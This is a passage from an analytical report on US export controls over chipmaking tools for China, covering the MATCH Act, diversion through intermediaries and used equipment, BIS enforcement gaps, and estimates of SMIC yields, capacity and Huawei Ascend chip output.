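Some American critics share the aim but want to leave the president free to bargain. Amuse on X argues that a fixed deadline would weaken his position, and cites the EUV case and the transfer of NXT:1980i licensing as results Washington got without such a law. Both were diplomatic successes, but the Dutch took over licensing for the NXT:1980i only in September 2024, during the year Chinese orders for it nearly tripled. The slower method therefore also gave buyers time to stock up.

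#### Its place in the defence bill

Since at least July 2026, the sponsors of the MATCH Act have tried to attach it to the defence act that Congress usually passes each year. It was due to join a package of Senate amendments that month, according to Office of Senator Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval the sponsors needed, agreed on 3 December. House and Senate leaders had already approved the addition, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Both chambers still had to pass the final package.

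The negotiators' one concession to toolmakers was to let ASML and Tokyo Electron service restricted machines with US permission, which earlier drafts would have blocked outright. How much this helps depends on the licence review policy, as it did for SMIC. ASML might keep much of its maintenance business under case-by-case review, but the new licence would be almost worthless under a policy of denial, which the original bill contained.

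The Dutch government rejected the US compromise on the MATCH Act. Trading Center's *ASML, l'Olanda respinge il compromesso USA sul MATCH Act*, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that Sjoerdsma still wanted to stop the bill and would consider how to counter it if it passed.

President Trump's position is less clear. A European official quoted by Digi24 said White House officials had told the Europeans that the bill was Congress's idea and that they had not wanted it. On 5 December, Mint's *The Nvidia scandal is emboldening China hawks* reported that the White House had signalled support for some of the export measures proposed for the defence act. The proposed measures include the curbs on Dutch and Japanese equipment. Jetten plans to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, where Trump will also host President Xi.

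## Intermediaries and second-hand tools

ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell many of their machines to listed firms without a US licence, but sales of American machines require one. A listed firm that cannot get an American tool directly may have another company buy it. On 12 September 2025 BIS added two Chinese companies to the Entity List for buying American tools for SMIC.

### GMC and Jicun

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List* (2025), GMC Semiconductor Technology (Wuxi) and Jicun Semiconductor Technology (Shanghai) acquired US-origin chipmaking equipment for two SMIC companies in Beijing that are on the Entity List, without the necessary licence. Suppliers now need a licence to send either GMC or Jicun anything subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS reviews applications under a presumption of denial.

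BIS gave its reasons in two sentences and did not state what kinds of tools the companies bought, how many, at what price, when or from whom. The purchases could have been anything from one used cleaning machine to a row of new etching tools.

The missing dates matter because BIS licensed many sales to SMIC before it tightened its policy in December 2024. If GMC and Jicun bought ordinary tools before then, they may have avoided asking for licences that BIS would have granted. BIS would more probably have refused licences for later purchases.

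BIS has not published its evidence. The listing is not a conviction, carries no fine, and leaves the equipment where it is. American suppliers now need a licence to sell to GMC or Jicun, but an unlisted company could take over the same role, and the seller might not learn who the real customer was.

### Trading companies and distributors

An older criminal case shows in more detail how a listed firm bought equipment through an intermediary. BIS had listed Chengdu GaStone Technology in August 2014. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty To Illegally Exporting Semiconductor Manufacturing Machine* describes how Lin Chen arranged for GaStone to buy an American wafer-cutting machine in December 2015. Chen was acting for Jiangsu Hantang, a trading company in Nanjing, and shipped the machine in its name to hide that GaStone would use it. Chen admitted knowing about the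 listing. A grand jury indicted Chen in 2020, and Chen pleaded guilty in October 2024.

BIS's penalties in early 2026 mostly concerned supplies to SMIC, according to Kharon. Apart from the Applied Materials settlement, they were small. In two of the cases, goods reached a listed firm through distributors even though the supplier was not trying to hide anything.

Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian company, makes polyvinyl alcohol brushes for cleaning wafers. It sold them to SMIC's Beijing companies through distributors and sometimes shipped them there directly. The sales came to about $400,000 between 2021 and 2024, and Coastal agreed to a penalty of $1.7 million, according to Arnold & Porter (2026). The brushes fall under EAR99, the residual category for goods that are subject to the EAR but not on the US control list. Coastal had no formal export compliance procedures at the time, and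 a senior executive told BIS that the company had not known it needed a licence to sell such simple goods to SMIC.

Exyte, a German engineering company, paid $1.5 million over its Shanghai subsidiary's role in supplying SMIC Beijing with goods that distributors already held in China. The subsidiary helped transfer about 884 EAR99 items on 13 occasions between March 2021 and March 2022, according to Akin Gump's *New Updates for 09-Jan-2026* (2026). Crowell & Moring (2026) valued the items at about $2.8 million, or roughly $3,200 each. The Bureau of Industry and Security blamed inadequate compliance controls. The subsidiary had not realised that US rules could apply to a sale between two companies in China.

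Suppliers may find it harder to check where their goods end up. Fisher-Owens, an export-control lawyer, told Kharon that until recently exporters could require Chinese distributors to name their customers. But Beijing has since told Chinese businesses to ignore certain US sanctions, which gives distributors a reason to refuse. Fisher-Owens expected some distributors to keep cooperating because they need their American and European suppliers.

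### Used machines

Chipmaking tools last for decades, and factories sell old ones when they modernise. Many second-hand machines for 200-millimetre wafers are more than 20 years old, yet some sell for as much as they did when new, according to KrASIA's *Red-hot Chinese chip investment fuels boom in used equipment*. Chinese chipmakers turned to Japan's used-equipment dealers after Washington restricted SMIC in 2020. By March 2021 the dealers were reporting that prices had risen 20 per cent in a year, according to a Nikkei Asia report summarised by Asia Times.

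Much of this trade is legal. A dealer in Japan can generally sell SMIC a used Japanese tool without a US licence, but not a used American one. The dealer could sell many used American tools to an unlisted Chinese factory, and if that factory passed one on to SMIC without a licence, US officials might never find out.

The trade publication DIGITIMES reported that SMIC, Hua Hong and other Chinese chipmakers were buying second-hand tools, including some that suppliers could not lawfully send to China (summarised in Tom's Hardware, *China Backdoors US Chip Sanctions, Buys Used Banned Equipment*). The report relied on anonymous industry sources, so it is much weaker evidence than a settlement or guilty plea.

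Three traders told the Financial Times in 2024 that Samsung and SK Hynix had been storing old machines since 2022 instead of selling them, according to Mobile World Live. The companies feared that the machines would go to China and cause trouble with the US government. This probably made used tools scarcer for every buyer, including factories that could lawfully have bought them.

Sources told Reuters that international banks regularly auction older chipmaking equipment (*Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power*, 2025). Reuters also found that auctions in China had sold older ASML lithography equipment as recently as October 2025. These auctions show that a second-hand market exists, but not that the buyers were on the Entity List or that the sales were illegal.

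### Parts for ASML machines

Chinese chipmakers have also bought parts to improve lithography machines they already own. ASML can maintain older DUV machines in China, but the rules bar it from improving their speed or overlay accuracy by more than 1 per cent, Fudzilla reports. Overlay accuracy is how precisely each layer of a chip lines up with the one beneath it, and it matters most when a factory makes advanced chips without EUV.

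In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese factories had got around this limit by buying lenses, sensors and improved wafer stages (the moving platforms that hold the wafer) on the secondary market (excerpted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*, 2025). They fitted these parts to machines such as the NXT:1980i, which they use to make 7-nanometre chips. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* reports that some of the parts came from dismantled machines outside China and that independent engineers installed them. It names SMIC among the companies involved. ASML replied that it follows the law and does not support upgrades beyond the permitted limits.

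The sources for the original report were anonymous, and it is unclear how many of the purchases broke the law. Whether a purchase was legal depends on where the part was made, how much American content it had, which country it left and which factory received it. Customs officers may struggle to tell an upgrade from an ordinary repair, because factories routinely replace many of the same components.

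Parts from older ASML machines also helped Chinese engineers build a prototype EUV machine in Shenzhen, Reuters reported. The government runs the project, and Huawei, a listed firm, coordinates the companies and institutes involved. Two people with knowledge of the work said engineers salvaged components from old machines and bought others second-hand. Networks of intermediary companies sometimes hid the final buyer. Two sources said the prototype also uses export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. Nikon declined to comment, and Canon said it was unaware of such reports.

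The team finished the prototype in early 2025. It could generate extreme ultraviolet light, but by December it had not made a working chip. The government's target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Second-hand parts were not enough. Former ASML engineers provided much of the knowledge, and the team still struggled to obtain optics like those that Zeiss makes for ASML. Brokers can find used sensors more easily than these mirrors, which take one specialist company months to produce.

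### Why whole machines are harder to divert

AI chips are much easier to divert than large tools. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) concerns a single defendant accused of sending high-end servers to China. The case has not been proved, but the alleged scale is plausible because servers are compact and buyers can install them without the manufacturer's help.

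ASML's engineers set up its large lithography machines at the factory and return for regular maintenance, and without that support the machines are not worth much, according to heise online's *China is said to have a functioning EUV lithography system*. Shah, Dey and Peverieri report in *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China* that the most advanced EUV machines are the size of a school bus and weigh 180 tons.

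These obstacles became important in 2026, when US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told ASML he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. ASML responded with a document, seen by Hawkins and Leonard (*US tells ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*), according to which 314 EUV machines were in operation and 26 were retired, none of them in China. ASML said that it can automatically detect when a machine loses its connection and that customers cannot move one without its help.

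US officials told the two reporters they had evidence that ASML had shipped EUV-related components and special transport equipment to China, but refused to show it. The officials would not say whether they had evidence that it had shipped a complete machine. ASML denied shipping either a machine or any part specially designed for one. The Dutch government said it had taken no action over the allegations.

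On the public evidence, there is probably no complete EUV machine in China, but there may be EUV parts. ASML's denial covers only what it shipped itself, and Reuters reported that about 100 recent graduates in China were taking apart and copying components from both EUV and DUV machines. Both accounts could be true if the EUV parts came from other sellers.

The same obstacles do less to prevent the diversion of older and simpler tools. A used etching machine may have been on the market for years, and independent engineers may know how to install it. Small parts such as brushes and sensors can be sent by parcel. Location tracking would therefore work best for large connected machines, and ASML already monitors its EUV machines closely. Tracking would do little to stop trade in parts from dismantled machines.

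### End-use checks

BIS checks whether goods have reached the right buyer partly through post-shipment verifications, in which an export control officer visits the declared end user to confirm that the goods are there and in proper use. If the officer cannot find the company, or the company refuses access, BIS rates the check "unverified" and is then supposed to put the company on a watch list.

Such visits are rare. BIS selected 642 shipments to China and Hong Kong for verification from fiscal year 2020 to 2024, out of 9.35 million exports, according to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). That is about one in 14,600. The ratio makes the system look somewhat weaker than it is, because the total includes every kind of product and BIS tries to pick risky shipments. But BIS also failed to complete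 some of the checks it had chosen:

- 99 of the 642 were still open, and officers had never carried out 23 of those.
- Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year.
- In 13 cases with unsatisfactory results, staff had not put the Chinese companies on the watch list.

BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. They accepted both of the audit's recommendations and acted on the 13 cases. In a separate audit of controls on Russia and Belarus, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General found weaknesses in how BIS selects risky shipments and follows up on violations, so the problems go beyond China.

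Even a well-run system would catch some kinds of diversion more easily than others. An officer who visited a trading company and found no factory would have good reason to ask where its etching machine had gone. A visit would reveal much less about brushes that a factory had already used up. In the Exyte case, Chinese distributors already had the goods, so a check on the original shipment might have found nothing wrong.

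BIS had only 11 export control officers worldwide in late 2024, according to a Senate subcommittee report covered by Newsday. The subcommittee also criticised a shortage of Chinese speakers and China specialists.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that BIS's enforcement arm had grown by 76 positions to 247, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies GAO Says* (2025). BIS asked for almost 200 more enforcement agents and 18 more export control officers for fiscal year 2026. Mondaq reports that it sought another 40 officers abroad for 2027. These officers would allow more visits, but they would still depend on Chinese companies and authorities for access.

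### How large is this trade?

There is no public figure for how much equipment reaches listed firms through intermediaries. The Exyte and Coastal cases total about $3.2 million over several years, less than 0.1 per cent of the $5.0 billion of equipment that the five toolmakers sold to restricted Chinese firms in 2024 alone. No one has shown that any large part of those 2024 sales was illegal. Adding the Applied Materials case, which the Bureau of Industry and Security valued at about $126 million including two failed shipments, would raise the total to about $129 million, or 2.6 per cent of the $5.0 billion.

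The total value of unlawful trade is certainly higher, since BIS gave no value for the GMC and Jicun purchases and investigators do not discover every sale. But even if trade through intermediaries were worth a hundred times as much as the Exyte and Coastal cases combined, it would equal about 6 per cent of one year's reported sales to restricted firms. Intermediaries therefore probably supply a small share, by value, of the equipment that listed firms buy.

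A part's price is a poor guide to its importance, however. A second-hand wafer stage costs far less than a new lithography machine, but it can raise the output of a machine that the factory cannot lawfully replace with a better one.

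## SMIC's advanced chips since the listing

SMIC began shipping 7-nanometre chips in July 2021, seven months after BIS put it on the Entity List. It has since introduced two denser processes and used them to make processors for Huawei's flagship phones and AI servers. By 2026 its best process packed transistors about as densely as one TSMC introduced around 2020. But industry insiders thought only about 40 per cent of SMIC's advanced chips worked, half the usual share.

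### The evidence from teardowns

SMIC publishes no roadmap for these processes, so the best evidence comes from firms that buy finished products, take out the chips and measure them. One of these firms, TechInsights, found the first 7-nanometre SMIC chip in a bitcoin-mining machine in 2022. The chip had been shipping for a year, and its process looked like a close copy of TSMC's, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*.

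Not everyone agreed that it was a 7-nanometre chip. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, pointed out that its main features were no closer together than those of TSMC's 10-nanometre process. TechInsights, in *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner*, had said only that the chip might lead to a true 7-nanometre process, though it later called it a 7-nanometre chip. The label matters little for judging the listing, because BIS had set a presumption of denial for tools unique to 10 nanometres and below, and SMIC was in that range on either view.

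The next chip, the Kirin 9000s, attracted much more attention. It was the processor in the Mate 60 Pro, a phone Huawei released in August 2023. TechInsights measured the chip at 107 square millimetres and identified SMIC as the manufacturer and the process as N+2, a second version of SMIC's 7-nanometre technology. Huawei had relied on TSMC for its best phone chips until US controls cut it off in late 2020.

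Progress then slowed. Huawei used N+2 again for its next two flagship phone chips. TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) showed that a laptop processor released in May 2025 also used N+2, although many people had expected a 5-nanometre chip. The successor, N+3, appeared late that year in the Kirin 9030, and TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) placed it well behind the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung.

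The most detailed public measurements come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, compared the Kirin 9030 with a chip made on TSMC's N6, an improved 7-nanometre process. SMIC's process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 108 million for TSMC's. SMIC had reduced the height and width of its basic circuit cell by 9.5 per cent each since N+2, so each cell takes up about 18 per cent less area.

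A chip's quality depends on power efficiency as well as density. Huawei's fastest core in the Kirin 9030 Pro draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 per cent more integer work on 1 watt. Some of that gap comes from Huawei's designs, but Apple also uses much newer TSMC processes.

In September 2026 Huawei launched the Kirin 9050 Pro, which stacks two chips. Huawei says this raised density from 155 million to 238 million transistors per square millimetre, according to Global Times' *Huawei launches high-performance Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026). The new figure counts the transistors in both layers but the area of only one. Huawei's counting method was already generous, giving 155 million for the older chip, where Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million. An analyst who studied photographs of the new chip concluded that SMIC made one layer on N+3 and the other on N+2, as IT之家's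 *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports. If so, the gain came from stacking rather than from a new SMIC process.

Kirin production is beyond the experimental stage. Huawei said in October 2026 that it had shipped more than 100 million products with Kirin chips since 2023, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei Announces 100 Million Shipments for Products With its Kirin Chips*. The total may include simpler chips made on older processes.

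The evidence is weaker for Ascend, Huawei's series of AI chips. A teardown of the Ascend 910C, its best model in 2025, found processor dies (the separate pieces of silicon inside a chip package) from TSMC and memory from South Korea, according to the research organisation Epoch AI, so the 910C is poor evidence of what SMIC can do. The Ascend 950, which followed in 2026, is better evidence. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that SMIC makes it on N+3, and Epoch AI thinks so too, though neither cites a teardown. Huawei said in September that large systems built from the 950 were in wide commercial use, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). The 950 has about half the computing power of Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2022.

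### How DUV machines print such small features

The light in the DUV machines that SMIC uses for its finest layers has a wavelength of 193 nanometres, against 13.5 for EUV, as heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* explains. One DUV exposure can print lines about 80 nanometres apart, measured from centre to centre. The finest wires in N+3 are 32.5 nanometres apart. SMIC bridges the difference with multiple patterning, which turns one printed line into two or four:

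1. A lithography machine prints lines at a spacing that DUV light can manage.
2. A deposition tool coats them with a thin film, and an etching tool removes the film everywhere except on the sides of each line.
3. Another etching step removes the original lines. Two thin strips now stand where there was one line, so the spacing has halved.
4. Repeating steps 2 and 3 with the strips as the starting lines halves the spacing again.
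5. Further exposures cut the long lines into the separate pieces that the circuit needs.

Ahmad and Wagner infer that SMIC makes the fins of its transistors by quadruple patterning, printing lines 128 nanometres apart and dividing the spacing by four to get 32. The lowest layer of wiring also appears to need quadruple patterning, while the next two layers, with spacings of 38 and 40 nanometres, need only double patterning.

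Deposition and etching tools do much of the extra work, so SMIC is partly making up for a machine it can't get from the Netherlands by using more tools of the kinds that Applied Materials, Lam Research and Tokyo Electron sell.

#### A worked example

Each added exposure step costs money and can ruin more chips. *The Fab visualizations* gives a rough industry estimate of nine steps for 7-nanometre logic with EUV and 30 to 34 with DUV alone. Suppose that a wafer holds 100 chips, each step costs $100 and 97.5 per cent of the chips survive each step. The cost and survival rate are invented, with the survival rate set so that nine steps give a normal yield.

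| | 9 passes | 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the passes | $900 | $3,200 |
| Share of chips that survive | 0.975⁹ = 80% | 0.975³² = 44% |
| Cost per working chip | $11 | $72 |

The cost per working chip rises more than sixfold, although the number of passes rises less than fourfold. The real increase in cost is smaller because an EUV pass costs much more than a DUV pass and a wafer has many other costs. But the example shows that a small risk at each step can halve the yield.

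### Good chips per wafer

The 40 per cent figure comes from unnamed industry insiders quoted by the Hindustan Times, who put the usual yield at 80 per cent. Epoch AI estimates that an Ascend 950 contains two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each. Roughly 143 dies of that size fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. At 80 per cent yield, a wafer gives 114 good dies, enough for 57 processors, while at 40 per cent it gives 57 dies, enough for 28.

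If SMIC's yield halves, each good chip costs twice as much to make, and SMIC must process twice as many wafers for the same output. That takes about twice as many machines, so a low yield makes SMIC more dependent on buying equipment.

Other reports give lower yields. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a 20 per cent yield from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Tom's Hardware reports the same yield for Cambricon, SMIC's other large AI customer.

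These numbers may not conflict, because a larger chip is more likely to contain a defect. Epoch AI illustrates this with a phone chip of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70 per cent. At the same defect density, the yield would be about 35 per cent for an Ascend 950 die and 18 per cent for the dies in the older 910C, which measure about 665 square millimetres. This is probably why Huawei chose smaller dies for the 950.

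### How many wafers SMIC can process

SMIC doesn't publish its advanced capacity, and outside estimates differ by more than a factor of two. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis's Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) expected SMIC to have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. They called this forecast conservative. CSIS's industry sources said SMIC was aiming for 50,000 by the end of 2025.

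Tom's Hardware gives lower figures. It reports a plan to increase production at 7 and 5 nanometres fivefold in two years, to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of about 20,000. It also puts total capacity at 22 nanometres and below at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025, and 45,000 wafers of 7-nanometre chips alone would fit only near the top of that range. The estimates may differ because some cover machines already running while others cover installed or planned capacity, or because some include factories that SMIC doesn't own.

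SMIC's accounts don't resolve this. Its revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Global Times' *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. But much of its recent growth has come from less advanced products, such as power-management and memory-controller chips for AI data centres. Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* describes SMIC as the only Chinese foundry that mass-produces 7-nanometre-class logic, so it can sell whatever it makes even if its yield is poor.

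### How many Ascend chips Huawei gets

The lowest estimate of Ascend output came from Jeffrey Kessler, the US Commerce Department official in charge of export controls. He told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The research firms' estimates for the same year are four times as high. KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* gives Huawei's reported production plan. Global Times' *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings* gives the newest shipment figures from the market research firm IDC, and Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Huawei xuất xưởng hơn 100 triệu chip Kirin* gives the comparison for 2025.

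| Who | Period | Number of chips | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler, Commerce Department | 2025 | At most 200,000 | Production capacity |
| Patel and colleagues | 2025 | 805,000 | Shipments, including chips with TSMC dies |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 800,000 | Production, including foreign parts |
| IDC | First half of 2025 | 300,000 | Shipments |
| IDC | First half of 2026 | 572,000 | Shipments |
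| Huawei's plan, in KrASIA | 2026 | 600,000 of the 910C | Target |
| Epoch AI | 2026 | 1.5 million | Production, modelled from memory supply |

IDC's count for the first half of 2025 already exceeds Kessler's limit for the whole year. His figure was therefore almost certainly too low as a forecast of Huawei's chip deliveries. But he was describing production capacity and may have left out chips built from stockpiled parts.

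Patel and colleagues say Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies for that stockpile from TSMC, in violation of export controls. Epoch AI says Huawei used a shell company, Sophgo, to buy the wafers. A 910C contains two dies and the older 910B contains one, so the 805,000 Ascend chips shipped in 2025 needed about 1.46 million dies. On these figures, TSMC could have supplied nearly every die for both 2024 and 2025, so Ascend shipments in those years are weak evidence about SMIC's production.

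A shortage of wafers also cannot explain why Kessler's figure is so low. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 of the 910C's large dies. At 20 per cent yield, 16 of them work, enough for eight processors. Making 200,000 processors a year would take about 2,100 wafers a month, less than 5 per cent of the capacity that Patel and colleagues estimate and about a tenth of the lower figure that Tom's Hardware implies. SMIC uses much of its advanced capacity for phone chips, which are smaller and more profitable.

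#### Memory as the tighter limit

Both research firms think the main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory. BIS restricted its sale to all of China in December 2024, and Samsung shipped about 7 million stacks there in the month before the rule took full effect. Patel and colleagues predicted that as this stock ran out, Huawei would make fewer Ascend chips in 2026 than in 2025 unless it could smuggle in more memory.

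But shipments almost doubled in the first half of 2026, according to IDC. Huawei got round part of the shortage by giving one version of the Ascend 950 a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can make in quantity. Epoch AI expects this version to account for 750,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips in 2026. Another 430,000 would be 910Cs with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory, and 80,000 would be 950s with newly smuggled memory. Only the remaining 240,000 would have Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI calls its smuggling estimate highly speculative, but its total for all chips matches what Huawei reportedly expects to ship.

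If SMIC makes all the dies for these 950s at 40 per cent yield, it needs about 3,100 wafers a month. That would be a small share of its capacity even on the low estimate, though the calculation leaves out packaging losses and the time SMIC needs to increase production of a new product. Huawei's problem in 2026 therefore looks more like a shortage of memory than of processor dies. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reports that Huawei admitted in September that supply could not keep up with demand.

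Even 1.5 million chips would provide little computing power by international standards. Epoch AI estimates that they would be equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2026.

### How much of this is due to the listing

Since the listing, SMIC has made the chips that BIS had tried to stop it from making, but with low yields and modest output. Both results have causes other than the listing, so neither is enough to show that it failed or that it worked.

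#### Tools bought before December 2020

SMIC's first 7-nanometre chips are weak evidence that the listing failed. According to TechInsights' *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, SMIC took two years to get from 14 nanometres to 7, so most of the development must have come before the listing. The title is misleading, because SMIC lacked only the most advanced Western equipment and could go on using the American, Dutch and Japanese machines it already had. Applied Materials sent SMIC the first implanter from South Korea less than four months before the chips began shipping, so the later machines in that series can have contributed little to them.

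#### Tools bought afterwards

SMIC's growth since then is harder to reconcile with an effective listing. To go from a first product to tens of thousands of wafers a month, SMIC needed many more machines, which it bought under American licences and directly from ASML and Tokyo Electron. CSIS's sources add that other Chinese companies acquired American tools that SMIC needed. Patel and colleagues also blame delays in imposing controls. Chinese buyers can often see a new US rule coming, and Japan and the Netherlands may take six months to match it, if they do at all, so buyers have time to order years' worth of equipment.

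No public record shows which machines in SMIC's advanced lines arrived before the listing and which after, so it is impossible to say how much smaller its output would be if purchases had stopped in December 2020. Without those purchases, N+3 and most of the later capacity would probably have been much harder to achieve, since SMIC would have had to take tools from its profitable older lines.

#### No EUV

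The lack of EUV machines probably explains much of the cost of SMIC's advanced chips and a good part of their low yield. SMIC lacks these machines because of the Dutch ban, so the 40 per cent yield is mostly evidence of that ban's effect rather than the Entity List's.

The lack of EUV machines only partly explains SMIC's difficulties. TSMC sold its original 7-nanometre process in large volumes from 2018 without EUV, which it introduced in a later version, so a well-equipped and experienced foundry can make such chips profitably with DUV machines. SMIC had less experience and lost some access to American tools and engineers. CSIS thought that more etching, deposition and inspection equipment would help SMIC raise its yield, which suggests that restrictions on these tools held it back.

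Even this effect is not due to the listing alone, because US rules on advanced chip factories have restricted the same tools since October 2022, whether or not the buyer is listed. The listing's own effect is easiest to judge in the 22 months before that, when it was the main US restriction on SMIC. During that time, BIS approved most licence applications, Applied Materials shipped 54 implanters without licences, and SMIC put 7-nanometre chips on the market. The listing probably slowed some deliveries, but it did not stop SMIC from producing advanced chips.

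The stricter licence policy of December 2024 may have more effect on SMIC's next process. David Dai of the broker Bernstein told the Hindustan Times that Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC could still reach about 138 million transistors per square millimetre, similar to TSMC's 5-nanometre process. That would probably require quadruple patterning on at least one more layer of wiring, and therefore even more deposition and etching. BIS now presumes denial of licences for American deposition and etching tools for SMIC's 300-millimetre factories, so Tokyo Electron and Chinese toolmakers are the most likely suppliers.

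## Huawei's partner factories and SMIC's unlisted affiliates

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and rules issued in 2020 cut it off from TSMC. SMIC makes Huawei's most advanced chips, but Huawei has reportedly been developing other suppliers since about 2022. The four companies most often named as part of this network are PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu in Shenzhen, Huawei's home city, and SiEn in Qingdao. BIS listed PXW in December 2022 and the other three in December 2024. In the two years between, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn could buy many American tools without a licence, and each became a major customer of all five toolmakers.

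### Who controls the factories?

The city formally owns the Shenzhen factories. According to the House Select Committee on the CCP, PXW, SwaySure and Pengxinxu all belong to Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a subsidiary of the agency that manages the city's state-owned assets. The group also owns SiCarrier, which makes chipmaking tools. In 2020 the city agency bought a large stake in Honor, then a Huawei phone brand, and the change of owner freed Honor from the restrictions on Huawei.

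The claim that Huawei is behind these factories became widely known in 2023, when Bloomberg reported on a presentation by the Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents American chip companies. According to Evertiq's *Huawei's building a secret chip manufacturing network*, the association said Huawei had bought at least two existing plants and was building three more. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* names the five as PXW, SwaySure, Pengxinxu, SiEn and Fujian Jinhua's memory plant. The association estimated that the Chinese government had given Huawei about $30 billion to speed its move into chip production. eeNews Europe's *Huawei reportedly building secret fab network* adds that a former Huawei executive runs PXW.

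The association described PXW as a producer of image sensors and radio chips, while the committee says it focuses on advanced logic chips. If the committee is right, American suppliers who knew this would have needed licences from October 2022 even if PXW was not listed.

Satellite images give some support to the reported links, though they show only that the companies' sites are close together, not who makes the decisions there. According to heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer*, the Financial Times published images from April 2025 of three new plants in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen. Huawei, SiCarrier and SwaySure reportedly run one each, and PXW and Pengxinxu have sites nearby. Heise online notes that chipmakers and toolmakers often work together, though not usually to this extent.

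The link to SiEn looks thinner. The committee's specific evidence is that Huawei at one point held serious talks about investing in it.

Later reports describe a larger network. In May 2025, DIGITIMES cited South Korean reports that Huawei directly or indirectly controlled seven chip companies with 11 factories. *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust* (2026) also gives 11 factories and notes that Huawei denies the network exists. Because the numbers match, the newer report may not be independent confirmation.

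When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, it found a significant risk that they would contribute to Huawei's efforts to help China make its own advanced chips for military modernisation. It did not say that Huawei owned or ran them. Public evidence makes it very likely that the companies work closely with Huawei, but it is less certain that Huawei controls them.

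The difference affects whether past sales were legal. If Huawei was operating a SwaySure production line, it was the end user, and an American supplier that knew this needed a licence to equip the line, even in 2023. If SwaySure ran the line itself and only hoped to sell memory to Huawei, the supplier could ship ordinary tools without a licence. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024) takes the first view and calls the network a scheme to evade sanctions. The Select Committee also believes that Huawei directs the factories, but it did not accuse any toolmaker of an illegal sale.

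### What the delay was worth

BIS listed PXW about ten weeks after Bloomberg reported in October 2022 that the company might help Huawei get around US sanctions. Listing the other three took much longer. The industry association named them in 2023, and Bloomberg reported in early 2024 that US officials were considering sanctions on them, according to South China Morning Post's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei’s secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*. The Select Committee's leaders urged the Commerce Department to act in October 2024, and BIS published the listings on 2 December. SwaySure, founded in March 2022, could therefore buy equipment as an unlisted company for 33 months. All three factories also had plenty of warning and time to order equipment early.

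The new suppliers SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn were each among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers between 2022 and 2024. Only five other companies in China were on all five lists, including SMIC's Beijing company and YMTC.

PXW and Pengxinxu have the same owner, and both make logic chips or similar products in the same part of Shenzhen. PXW was on the Entity List and Pengxinxu was not, and only Pengxinxu was among the American toolmakers' top 30 Chinese customers. The listing probably reduced American sales to PXW, although the two companies may also have been at different stages of construction.

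Patel and colleagues estimated in October 2024 that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, making it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The network had spent almost nothing in 2022, and the 2024 estimate was 27 per cent above the 2023 figure, which implies about $13 billion over the two years. More than half of the equipment came from American companies, or at least $3.65 billion worth in 2024. That is over four times what the three American toolmakers sold that year to Chinese firms already on a US restricted list.

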